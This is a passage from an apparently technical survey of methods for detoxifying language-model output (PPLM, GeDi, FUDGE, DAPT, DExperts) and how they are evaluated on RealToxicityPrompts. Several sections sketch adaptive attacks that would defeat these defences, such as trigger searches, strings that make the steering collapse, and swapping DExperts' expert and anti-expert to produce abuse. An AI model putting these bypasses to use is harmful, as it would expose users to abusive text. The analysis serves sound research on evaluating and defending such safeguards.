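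PPLM performed far worse on natural text than on triggers. Xu and colleagues ran it on the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with Perspective API. PPLM lowered the average toxicity score from 0.49 to 0.46, while their own method lowered it to 0.26. On 5,000 prompts for creative writing, PPLM lowered the average from 0.22 to 0.19. It also made the text much more repetitive. A diversity measure based on the share of distinct words and word pairs fell from 62 to 19 on the toxic prompts and from 54 to 13 on the writing prompts.

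These figures may be unfair to PPLM. Its developers warn in the *PPLM* code repository that the best settings for two other versions, one of them in the widely used Transformers library, differ from the published ones by a factor of about five. Xu and colleagues built their experiments on Transformers and do not list the PPLM settings they used. Their texts also ran to as many as 200 tokens, which gave the repeated shifts of the cache more time to degrade the text. Poor tuning could explain much of the repetition. It explains the small drop in toxicity less convincingly, because steering strong enough to ruin the text should have removed more of the abuse.

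The likelier reason is the prompts themselves. A trigger is a few odd tokens, and once GPT-2 has been steered into a harmless first sentence, little in the prompt makes it likely to turn hostile again. An openly abusive passage makes the model more likely to continue in the same tone at every later token. This would explain why one method could almost eliminate the effect of an optimised attack but barely affect prompts that take no skill to write, although no study has compared the two kinds of prompt under identical settings.

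PPLM was also slow. Xu and colleagues found that it took 7.7 times as long per token as plain GPT-2, because every token required several backward passes. When Liu and colleagues compared detoxification methods in 2021, they ran PPLM on 1,000 prompts instead of the 10,000 they used for the others. A method guided by forward passes alone would take less compute to use and to attack.

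## Discriminator-guided decoding with GeDi in 2020

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", uses a small language model to correct the word choices of a larger one, without computing any gradients during generation. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found that it made GPT-2's output less toxic and slowed generation only modestly. But they tested it on 100 prompts with one continuation each, and none of the prompts was an optimised trigger.

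### Scoring every candidate token in two passes

The small model is class-conditional, meaning that, like CTRL, it starts from a control code that selects the kind of text it predicts. For detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained it with one code for clean comments and another for toxic ones. The comments came from the Jigsaw competition, which was also the source of PPLM's training data.

A class-conditional model can also classify text. If a comment is easier to predict with the toxic code than with the clean one, it is probably toxic. Write c for the clean code, c̄ for the toxic one and x₁…xₜ for a text of t tokens. In simplified form, with both classes equally common, Bayes' rule gives

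P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(1/t) / [P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(1/t) + P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)^(1/t)]

The exponent 1/t corrects for length. Without it, small differences multiply over a long text until the result is close to 0 or 1 whatever the next token is, so it can't help choose that token. Salesforce's plain-language article on the method, *GeDi*, gives an example from sentiment control. A happy sentence has an average loss of 2.4 per token with the positive code and 2.9 with the negative one. The formula turns this difference into a 62% probability that the sentence is positive. If the sentence had eight tokens, leaving out the exponent would raise the probability to 98%.

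To choose each new token, GeDi goes through these steps:

1. The large model computes its usual probabilities, P_LM.
2. The small model runs twice on the text so far, once with each code. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers into a value of P(c | xₜ) for every candidate token xₜ, meaning the probability that the text is clean if that token comes next.
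4. The program reweights the large model's probabilities, removes some candidates and picks a token.

An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each of about 50,000 candidates. GeDi needs two runs and some arithmetic.

Comparing the two codes also cancels out whatever they have in common. Salesforce trained a small model on film reviews and gave it the opening of a novel. The small model, writing by itself with the positive code, soon drifted into a film review. When the contrast between its two codes guided GPT-2, the text still read like a novel, with a warmer tone. Similarly, a model trained on Jigsaw comments should not make GPT-2 write like an internet commenter.

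### Weighting, filtering and training

GeDi reweights the candidates with

P_w(xₜ) ∝ P_LM(xₜ) · P(c | xₜ)^ω

where the exponent ω is the steering strength. At ω = 0 the formula gives back the large model's own distribution, and at ω = 1 it is Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues used ω = 30. This is less extreme than it looks, because the exponent 1/t keeps the values of P(c | xₜ) close together.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible. The table shows how their probabilities change as ω rises.

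| Token | P(c \| xₜ) | ω = 0 | ω = 1 | ω = 10 | ω = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| Mild complaint | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Polite word | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

At ω = 1, the insult is still the most likely token. At ω = 30, its probability is close to zero, but the token that the large model ranked least likely now has a probability of 0.85. Strong steering reduces fluency because it promotes words that the large model rated unlikely.

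A filter then removes candidates that are still too risky. It keeps every token for which P(c | xₜ) is above a threshold τ. It also keeps the least toxic tokens, in order, until they make up at least a share ρ of the reweighted probability. With ρ = 0.8 and no token above τ, the filter would delete the insult in the ω = 10 column, because the other two tokens add up to 0.90. It would keep the insult in the ω = 1 column, because the others add up to only 0.46. The filter therefore always keeps an abusive token whose reweighted probability exceeds 1 − ρ. This rule prevents the filter from deleting most of the likely candidates, but it also makes the filter weakest when a prompt strongly favours abuse.

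The small model has to be a good classifier as well as a good predictor, so Krause and colleagues trained it with a mixture of two losses:

L = λ L_g + (1 − λ) L_d

The generative loss L_g is the average of −ln P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, code) over the tokens of the training comments, where each comment is paired with its correct code. The discriminative loss L_d is the average of −ln P(correct code | comment), computed with Bayes' rule. Setting λ = 1 gives an ordinary class-conditional model, and lowering λ gives more weight to telling the classes apart.

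### Speed

On GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters, Krause and colleagues measured these times per token:

| System | Seconds per token | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 XL | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| With GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| With PPLM | 3.116 | 13 minutes |

GeDi takes 1.6 times as long as plain GPT-2 XL, and PPLM takes 52 times as long. Salesforce's article gives a lower estimate for PPLM, with nearly 2,000% added time, or about 20 times as long, and Xu and colleagues measured a still lower ratio on a smaller GPT-2. Differences in settings and hardware may explain the spread, but GeDi is several times faster than PPLM by any of these estimates.

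GeDi also needs less access to the large model because it uses only the output probabilities. It can therefore guide a model whose weights are secret, provided that both models divide text into the same tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) reported in the final version of *GeDi*, published in November 2021, that the method also made GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, less toxic.

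### The detoxification test of 2020

For the original test, Krause and colleagues took toxic comments from the Jigsaw data and cut them off partway. They kept an opening as a prompt only if a separate toxicity classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, classified it with low confidence. They generated 100 samples from each system, and human annotators rated each sample's toxicity from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (clearly toxic) and its linguistic quality from 1 to 4.

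Plain GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45 for toxicity. GeDi lowered the average to 1.17, and a version with the small model trained on the generative loss alone lowered it to 1.13. A gap of 0.04 on 100 samples is too small to rank the two versions, so the test does not show that the discriminative loss improved detoxification. Rated quality did not fall, and for the version trained on both losses it rose from 3.23 to 3.44, which Salesforce describes as bordering on statistical significance (p = 0.05).

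These averages don't show how many samples were toxic. An average of 1.45 means that between 23% and 45% of the ratings were above 1, depending on the mix of twos and threes, and an average of 1.17 means that between 9% and 17% were. GeDi therefore removed much of the toxicity, but far from all of it.

The prompts fall on the border between neutral and openly toxic. As with hard natural prompts, a person had finished each one abusively, but the researchers selected them by the toxicity score of the opening, without checking how models continued it. Salesforce says the prompts were designed to produce toxic text more often than usual, yet more than half of plain GPT-2's continuations received the lowest toxicity rating. The test was harder than one using ordinary web sentences, but much easier than one using prompts that had already led several models to produce toxic text.

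Salesforce also includes a few samples for more aggressive prompts. One prompt is an unfinished sentence that plain GPT-2 would have turned into an incitement to suicide. With GeDi, the text shifted to assigning players to sports teams, which is harmless but has little to do with the prompt. A handful of chosen examples cannot show how often GeDi succeeds on such prompts.

### What greedy decoding hides

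Krause and colleagues generated all their samples by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with a penalty on repeating words. They did this to keep the comparison fair. GeDi's filter concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which under random sampling tends to raise quality and reduce variety, so comparing quality alone would have favoured GeDi.

The drawback of greedy decoding is that it gives one fixed continuation per prompt, so a test cannot detect toxicity in the others. In the ω = 10 column above, it would always choose the mild complaint, and the test would record no toxicity. Without the filter, random sampling would produce the insult one time in ten, and 25 samples would include it at least once 93% of the time. Greedy decoding can also overstate toxicity, as in the ω = 1 column, where it would always choose the insult even though steering had made it slightly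 less likely.

Later tests with random sampling found toxic output that greedy decoding can miss. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) lists GeDi's toxicity probability on common prompts as 0.217, with 25 samples per prompt.

GeDi still fails on some harder prompts, even when sampling almost always picks the most likely token. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) used this setting to draw three continuations for each of 1,199 hard natural prompts. GeDi lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 64% to 25%, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 7.5.

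### Where an adaptive attack would start

GeDi would take less computation to attack than PPLM. For a known target sentence, one pass of the large model and two of the small one give every probability the attacker needs. GeDi has no inner gradient steps to differentiate through, so the 2019 trigger search would need little change. The filter has no useful gradient, but the attacker could leave it out when shortlisting candidates, as with PPLM's inner steps.

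The formula for P_w also implies that GeDi steers less when the text already looks very clean. This is a weakness because the classification covers the whole text, including the prompt. Suppose the probability that the text is clean is 0.50 and an insult would lower it to 0.45. Because the formula raises these probabilities to the 30th power, the insult's odds against a neutral token would fall by a factor of about 24. If the prompt had already raised the probability to 0.88, the same evidence from the insult would lower it only to 0.86, and the insult's odds would fall by a factor of about 2. The filter would also stop working if both values were above τ.

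An attacker could therefore look for a string that is far more likely in clean comments than in toxic ones under the small model, but that still leads GPT-2 towards abuse. Ordinary polite text may not be enough, because the exponent 1/t averages the evidence over tokens, and most words are about equally common in clean and toxic comments. An optimised string need not contain such words. The 2020 test did not examine whether one string can meet both conditions.

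### FUDGE and the attribute of the finished text

GeDi's discriminative loss trains the small model to classify complete comments, but during generation it has to classify fragments. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a predictor on fragments directly. They took each labelled text, cut it off after every token and gave each piece the label of the whole. The predictor thus learns to estimate, from an unfinished text, whether the finished one will have the attribute a. FUDGE then multiplies:

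P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ P(a | x₁…xₜ) · P_LM(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

This accounts for words that are harmless in themselves but tend to lead to a particular kind of text. When Yang and Klein steered GPT-2 towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" before using any of the listed space words. An insult can also begin with harmless words, so looking ahead in this way might help with toxicity too.

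To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens with the highest probability under the large model. It has no exponent like ω. Yang and Klein point out that adding one would be trivial, but they left it out because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. On topic control, human raters marked 74% of FUDGE's passages as on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and judged FUDGE slightly more fluent. Generating the 420 passages took 15 minutes with FUDGE and a few hours with PPLM.

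Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and formal translation, and mentioned detoxification only as a possible use. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) later tested it for detoxification, training a FUDGE predictor on the Jigsaw data and adding the exponent that FUDGE lacked, with values from 1 to 9. FUDGE still produced some text above the toxicity limits. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, also describes versions of guided decoding that correct computer code and keep image descriptions accurate.

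*TRACE* went further in predicting the finished text. It replaces the learned predictor with a simpler statistical model of language that can compute the average over all possible endings exactly. It reports a toxicity probability of 0.026, compared with 0.217 for GeDi, but this gap probably overstates the improvement. *TRACE* took most of its comparison figures from earlier papers, and its own test gave undefended GPT-2 only 0.254, about half of what studies from 2020 and 2021 had measured. Changes in the Perspective API could account for much of that difference.

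## RealToxicityPrompts and detoxifying fine-tuning in 2020

The original GeDi test used only 100 prompts. That same year, Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts, and used it to compare five ways of detoxifying GPT-2. All five lowered toxicity, but even with the two best methods, GPT-2 still wrote at least one toxic continuation for many of the openly toxic prompts: 59% after further training on clean text and 49% with PPLM.

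### 100,000 half-sentences from the web

According to the Allen Institute for AI's project website, the prompts imitate the half-written sentences that people type into autocomplete systems. Gehman and colleagues took them from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. OpenWebText contains about 8 million web pages linked from reasonably popular Reddit posts. The researchers split the pages into sentences, dropped the very short and very long ones, and scored the rest with Perspective API.

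Only 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues instead drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score ranges: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75. They split each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored the two halves separately. After further filtering, 21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic prompts remained. The average prompt has about 12 tokens.

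Half of the sampled sentences were toxic as a whole, but only 22% of the prompts are, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must be harmless openings of toxic sentences. The non-toxic prompts as a group therefore probably lead to abuse more often than ordinary web text does, so failure rates on them overstate the risk to a typical user.

Without detoxification, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on the toxic ones. GPT-3, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, had 0.50 and 0.87, so size alone did not protect against toxic output.

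Some of the prompts probably come from GPT-2's training data. Gehman and colleagues estimated that OpenWebText and the original WebText overlap by about 29%, with at least 2.3 million documents in common. GPT-2 may have memorised how a few of the test sentences end.

### The five methods

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues GPT-2's ordinary next-token training on a chosen set of documents. Gehman and colleagues ranked OpenWebText by toxicity and took the lowest-scoring 2%, about 150,000 documents, none of which scored above 0.032 or supplied any test prompts. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on this set for three passes. Only the weights change, so the model runs at its usual speed.

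Gehman and colleagues modeled their attribute-token method on CTRL's control tokens. They put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token before each document in a random sample of about 150,000, then trained GPT-2 further on them. To generate text, they put the non-toxic token before the prompt.

A random sample is a weak basis for this method. If about 98% of the documents are non-toxic, the non-toxic marker stands in front of nearly everything. By Bayes' rule,

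p(document | non-toxic) = p(document) × p(non-toxic | document) / 0.98

so the marker can make a harmless document only about 2% more likely. It should make toxic documents much less likely, but an abusive sentence inside a mostly harmless document still has the non-toxic marker in front of it.

**Vocabulary shifting.** Here the program adds a fixed correction to GPT-2's logits:

new logits = z + βw

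where w holds one learned number for every token in the vocabulary, reflecting how strongly the token is associated with non-toxic text. Gehman and colleagues learned these numbers from the cleanest and the most toxic documents while keeping GPT-2's weights fixed, and set the steering strength β to 3. If an insult's number is 1 lower than a neutral word's, the correction divides the insult's odds against that word by e³, or about 20. The correction is the same after every prompt, so "pig" gets the same treatment in an article about farming as in an insult.

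**Word filtering.** The program gives zero probability to any token that would complete a word on a public list of swear words and slurs.

PPLM, the fifth method, uses gradients from a toxicity classifier to shift GPT-2's cache. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues therefore ran it on only 10,000 prompts with 10 continuations each, which takes 16 days at that speed. The full test, with 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, would have taken more than a year on the same hardware.

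### Results on toxic and non-toxic prompts

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 18.0 |
| Attribute tokens | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 18.9 |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 | not published |
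| Vocabulary shift | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 19.0 |
| DAPT | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 18.6 |
| PPLM (10 continuations) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 | not published |

The word filter worked as designed and stopped GPT-2 from producing any word on its list, yet GPT-2 still wrote toxic text for 81% of the toxic prompts. Threats, sexual remarks and insults made of ordinary words can get past such a list, as can disguised spellings. In one published sample, undefended GPT-3 replaced letters of a swear word with symbols, and the text still scored 0.62.

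DAPT did much better, although its training documents must have contained almost no hostile passages to learn from. It cut the toxicity probability by 52% on non-toxic prompts but by only 33% on toxic ones. Much of this difference arises because the measure is based on the worst of 25 continuations, so it stays high until toxic continuations become rare. If all prompts within each group were equally risky, DAPT would have lowered the share of toxic continuations from 2.6% to 1.0% on non-toxic prompts and from 8.1% to 3.5% on toxic ones, cuts of 60% and 57%. Under that assumption, DAPT worked about equally well on both groups, and the toxic prompts still failed more often because their starting rate was three times as high. An attacker who can find a prompt with a high enough starting rate can therefore cancel the benefit.

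The same procedure can also make a model more toxic. Gehman and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic 2% of OpenWebText. Its toxicity probability was 0.96 on toxic prompts and 0.77 on non-toxic ones. With no prompt, it was 0.93, compared with 0.33 for plain GPT-2 and 0.09 after DAPT on clean text. Detoxifying a model before publishing its weights therefore gives little protection against someone willing to train it further.

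The perplexities in the table measure how well each model predicts human-written web pages. Gehman and colleagues took the small increases as a sign that detoxification had not weakened the model. But these perplexities do not measure the fluency of the model's own text. Liu and colleagues applied DAPT to GPT-2 Large and found that the perplexity of its generated text rose from 25.5 to 31.2.

### Ten continuations against twenty-five

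PPLM has the lowest toxicity in the table, but it had only 10 chances per prompt to produce something toxic, while the other methods had 25. Suppose that each continuation has the same probability q of being toxic, whatever the prompt. The share of prompts with no toxic continuation is then (1 − q)¹⁰ after 10 draws and (1 − q)²⁵ after 25, which is the earlier share raised to the power 2.5. For PPLM this gives

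non-toxic prompts: 1 − (1 − 0.17)^2.5 ≈ 0.37

toxic prompts: 1 − (1 − 0.49)^2.5 ≈ 0.81

These are upper bounds, because prompts differ in risk. Many of the riskier prompts fail in the first 10 draws and the remaining ones are mostly safer, so the next 15 draws add fewer failures than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, 17% of the prompts always produce toxic text and the rest never do, so the toxicity probability stays at 0.17 however many draws there are. In a milder case, half of the prompts are completely safe and each of the others has a 34% chance of failing within 10 draws. The average probability is again 0.17 at 10 draws, but at 25 draws it is 0.32, below the 0.37 that the formula predicts.

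The general argument uses Jensen's inequality. Let sᵢ be the chance that prompt i stays clean for 10 draws. Its chance of staying clean for 25 is sᵢ^2.5. This function is convex (its graph curves upwards), so the average of sᵢ^2.5 over all prompts is at least the average of sᵢ, itself raised to the power 2.5. The expected share of non-toxic prompts that stay clean for 25 draws is therefore at least 63%, and the expected share that fail is at most 37%.

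With 25 continuations, PPLM's toxicity probability would thus have been between 0.17 and 0.37 on non-toxic prompts and between 0.49 and 0.81 on toxic ones. DAPT's values, 0.23 and 0.59, fall within these ranges, so the experiment does not show which method was better. Both of PPLM's upper bounds are below the values for plain GPT-2, so the number of draws does not explain all of PPLM's advantage over GPT-2. On toxic prompts, however, the remaining advantage could be as small as seven percentage points.

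PPLM also differed from the other methods in model size and sampling rule. It steered a larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, but this probably mattered little, because that model had toxicity probabilities of 0.85 and 0.47 without PPLM. The sampling rule may have mattered more. PPLM chose each token from the ten most probable, whereas the other methods used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which often leaves more candidates. Gehman and colleagues did not run plain GPT-2 with PPLM's sampling rule, so they could not separate the effect of steering from the effect of having fewer candidates.

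A later test casts further doubt on PPLM's low scores. Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 non-toxic prompts, 25 continuations per prompt and nucleus sampling. Its toxicity probability was 0.518, compared with 0.520 for the undefended model. PPLM's figure is well above the upper bound of 0.37, so the number of continuations cannot explain the gap between the two studies. Weak steering is not an obvious explanation either, since Liu and colleagues used steps ten times as large. The different sampling rule may explain part of the gap, but they also changed the base model and retrained the classifier.

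### Prompts that defeated every method

The 1,225 hard natural prompts, for which all five undefended models produced a continuation scoring at least 0.9 for toxicity, make up 1.2% of the set. The detoxified versions of GPT-2 also produced such continuations for 327 of them. The paper does not specify whether these versions include PPLM. If they do, the 327 can only come from the 10,000 prompts given to PPLM, and the full set probably contains many more such prompts.

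The paper gives four harmless-looking examples, each of which breaks off where an insult or a crude word would fit. In one, the writer recalls that some men started swearing, and the prompt ends just before the name they called the writer. For all four examples, GPT-2's mildest continuation scored below 0.1 for toxicity and its worst scored above 0.9.

Such prompts also raise the question of what should count as toxic. A story about men shouting insults may reasonably quote one, but Perspective API scores the words regardless of who is speaking, so a model has to avoid the natural continuation to pass the test. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be text that many readers would accept in a novel or a news report.

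At least 10% of the 1,225 prompts came from factually unreliable news sites or from pages shared in subreddits that Reddit later banned or restricted. Most of the others had no such obvious origin, so excluding those sources would not have solved the problem.

Selecting the 327 prompts was, in effect, a crude adaptive attack. Gehman and colleagues searched a fixed list of natural sentences and kept those that worked against all the defended models. This requires no gradients, only the models' output and a way to score it. A real attacker has an easier task, because a prompt has to defeat only one system. Each method failed on at least these 327 prompts, and probably on many more. However, the selection relied on random samples, so some of the prompts might not produce such extreme text in a new run.

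The study did not test optimised triggers. The 2019 trigger search could be run against DAPT unchanged, because the fine-tuned model has the same architecture as GPT-2 and no added steering step. An attacker with the weights could compute exact gradients using no more compute than the original search. Vocabulary shifting would only add a constant to each logit. Of the five methods, only PPLM would make the search much slower.

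### The same classifier for training and testing

Perspective API both selected the clean documents for DAPT and graded its output, so the evaluation can miss the same errors that affected the training data. For example, if the classifier gives a low toxicity score to a prejudiced statement in polite words, the statement can enter the clean training set, and a model that learns to write similar statements will still score well. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity across the field. In their review, 29 papers used Perspective API to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. PPLM was less exposed to the problem because its classifier was trained on human labels, though these came from the Jigsaw competition.

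The classifier also made mistakes in sorting the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in 2023, the score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while the score for one containing a common swear word rose from 0.11 to 0.89. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The 2020 toxic group therefore probably included many harmless sentences, and the failure rates of 0.49 and 0.59 may understate how often the methods failed on prompts that were actually toxic.

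Rescoring the continuations has the opposite effect, because the newer version of the classifier gives lower scores overall. Pozzobon and colleagues found that scores fell unevenly. In continuations from an earlier comparison of detoxification methods, DAPT's measured toxicity fell more than that of most other methods. How DAPT compares with them therefore depends partly on when the same text is scored.

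### Moving detoxification into pretraining

DAPT and attribute tokens are both attempts to correct a model that has already learned from abusive text. Later researchers labelled or removed such text during the original training.

Control tokens seem to work much better when a model learns them from the start. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compared ordinary pretraining with pretraining that used control tokens, and searched for the prompts that drew the most toxic replies from each model. Replies to the most effective prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the one with control tokens. Because the search ran against each model separately, this is stronger evidence than a test with fixed prompts, though another search method might find worse prompts.

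*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag at random points within unsafe passages instead of labelling whole documents. The tags make up 5% of each passage's length and never appear in safe text. During generation, the program avoids continuations that make the tag likely, so the model's own predictions serve as a toxicity detector.

Removing all toxic text from training data may make later detoxification less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. Before any detoxification, adding 10% toxic data raised the average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 31 to 46 on a scale of 0 to 100. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers, the model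 trained with toxic data scored 13, compared with 30 for the model trained only on clean data. Li and colleagues suggest that exposure to toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more precisely.

The benefit was less clear when they steered the models' internal activations, an approach related to PPLM. At the strongest setting, the model with toxic data scored 7 and the clean one 13, but the model with toxic data also had a much higher perplexity on web text, about 25 compared with 18. At similar perplexities of about 17 and 18, the two scored 14 and 13, so most of the apparent gain on these prompts disappears when the models are about equally fluent.

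Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a gradient-based search for strings that elicit harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against each model. With strong steering, the rate fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic data. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight, and the steered model trained with toxic data was also less fluent. Li and colleagues do not say whether they optimised the strings against the steered models, so the lower rates may reflect an attack that was not adapted to the steering.

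Filtering has worked better for dangerous knowledge than for toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without text related to biological threats still lacked that knowledge even after someone tampered with them. It also notes that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or otherwise harmful content were sometimes less robust to certain adversarial inputs after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. This is probably because a dangerous procedure requires specific facts that a model may never have seen, while an insult needs only common words, and an attacker can put an example in the prompt.

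## Ensembles of expert and anti-expert models in 2021

Detoxifying a model by fine-tuning uses only clean text, but in 2021 Liu and colleagues also trained a model on abusive comments so that they could subtract its predictions from GPT-2's. Their method, DExperts (short for "decoding-time experts"), lowered the toxicity probability on ordinary prompts from 0.52 to 0.13, further than any other method in their comparison. They did not test it on toxic prompts or triggers, though they did select difficult prompts for a parallel test on sentiment. In that test, 94% of continuations had the intended positive tone after neutral prompts, but only 36% did after negative ones.

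### Adding one model and subtracting another

DExperts runs three language models side by side. The base model keeps its original weights. The expert is a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on civil comments, and the anti-expert is a copy fine-tuned on toxic ones. At every step all three read the text so far and compute a logit for each token in the vocabulary. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the program draws the next token from

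softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the steering strength, which Liu and colleagues set to 2 for detoxification. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule can be written as

P̃(xₜ) ∝ P(xₜ) · [P⁺(xₜ) / P⁻(xₜ)]^α

At α = 2, if the expert gives a token four times the probability that the anti-expert does, DExperts multiplies the token's weight by 16. If both give it the same probability, its weight doesn't change. GeDi first turns a similar contrast into a probability for the whole text, whereas DExperts applies the ratio directly to the next token.

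The comments came from a second Jigsaw competition. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and as civil if none did, which gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million civil comments. The expert is there mainly so that subtracting one model from the other cancels most of the commenting style they share, as with GeDi's two codes.

Before combining the logits, the program discards every token outside the base model's nucleus (p = 0.9). The following made-up example uses a vocabulary of four tokens and α = 2.

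| Token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio squared | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Complaint | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Neutral word | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 3.06 | 0.58 |
| Compliment | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 6.25 | 0 |

The insult was the most likely token, but its probability drops to 0.04. The compliment has the best ratio, but its probability is zero because the other three tokens already add up to 0.95 and the truncation removes it. Without the truncation, its probability would have been 0.28. The truncation protects fluency because it prevents the two small models from bringing back a word that is improbable under the base model.

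### A limit set by the base model

The truncation also limits detoxification, though this is an inference from the formula that Liu and colleagues did not test. If a prompt fills the nucleus V′ with toxic tokens, the next token will be toxic at any steering strength α, because tokens outside V′ have probability zero.

Suppose two insults have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25 as the next word after a prompt. Together they exceed the 0.9 threshold, so the nucleus contains nothing else. If the expert penalizes the second insult less, a larger α makes that insult more likely, but no value of α produces a polite word.

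Few natural sentences will meet this condition, because the prompt has to put at least 90% of the probability on toxic tokens at a single step. If the nucleus contains even one harmless token, the ensemble can still choose it, as long as the expert prefers it strongly enough. The condition should be easier to meet partway through a word, since GPT-2 splits many insults into several tokens, and after the first token the nucleus may contain only the one that completes the insult. The ensemble can then avoid the insult only by not choosing its first token.

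An attacker with the weights of all three models could bypass the ensemble without filling the nucleus, by finding a string after which the expert and the anti-expert give nearly the same next-token predictions. This would shrink z⁺ − z⁻ towards zero, and the ensemble would behave like plain GPT-2. Both models were trained on ordinary comments, and nothing in that training pushes their predictions apart after gibberish. As with GeDi, the trigger search of 2019 would work with few changes, though it would need three forward passes per candidate string instead of one.

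### The comparison on non-toxic prompts

For the main test, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, except for PPLM, for which they used 1,000 prompts.

| System | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
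| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.125 | 0.307 | 32.5 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 |

The labels small, medium and large refer to the size of the expert and anti-expert, not the base model. The large version cut the toxicity probability by 75% and raised perplexity by 27%. DAPT raised perplexity almost as much, by 23%, but cut the toxicity probability by only 31%.

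GeDi came closest on toxicity among the earlier methods but more than doubled the perplexity. Part of that increase may come from its recommended settings, which include a penalty for repeating words. Such a penalty pushes the model towards rarer words, and GeDi's output had the largest share of distinct words in the comparison.

Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned models. Generating text from the expert alone barely reduced toxicity, even though it had trained on more than a million civil comments. Using only the anti-expert was much more effective, but it raised perplexity to 52.0 and made the text more repetitive. In that version, the base model takes the expert's place and the logits become 3z − 2z⁻ at α = 2, so the subtraction removes whatever distinguishes online comments from other web text, along with the abuse.

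DExperts needs little toxic text. After three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 comments each, an expert and an anti-expert lowered toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The method also works without the base model's weights. On Ada, a small GPT-3 model, it reduced the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, even though OpenAI's interface revealed the probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens. Anyone who wants abusive text can use the method just as easily, because swapping the expert and the anti-expert steers the model toward toxicity.

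A toxicity probability of 0.128 still leaves some risk for a service with many users. If all prompts were equally risky, about 0.5% of DExperts' continuations would be toxic, compared with 2.9% for plain GPT-2. With 100 continuations per prompt instead of 25, the toxicity probability could be as high as 0.42.

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published continuations in 2023, and PPLM, GeDi and DExperts kept nearly the same relative positions. DExperts' advantage over the other two therefore does not depend on the classifier version.

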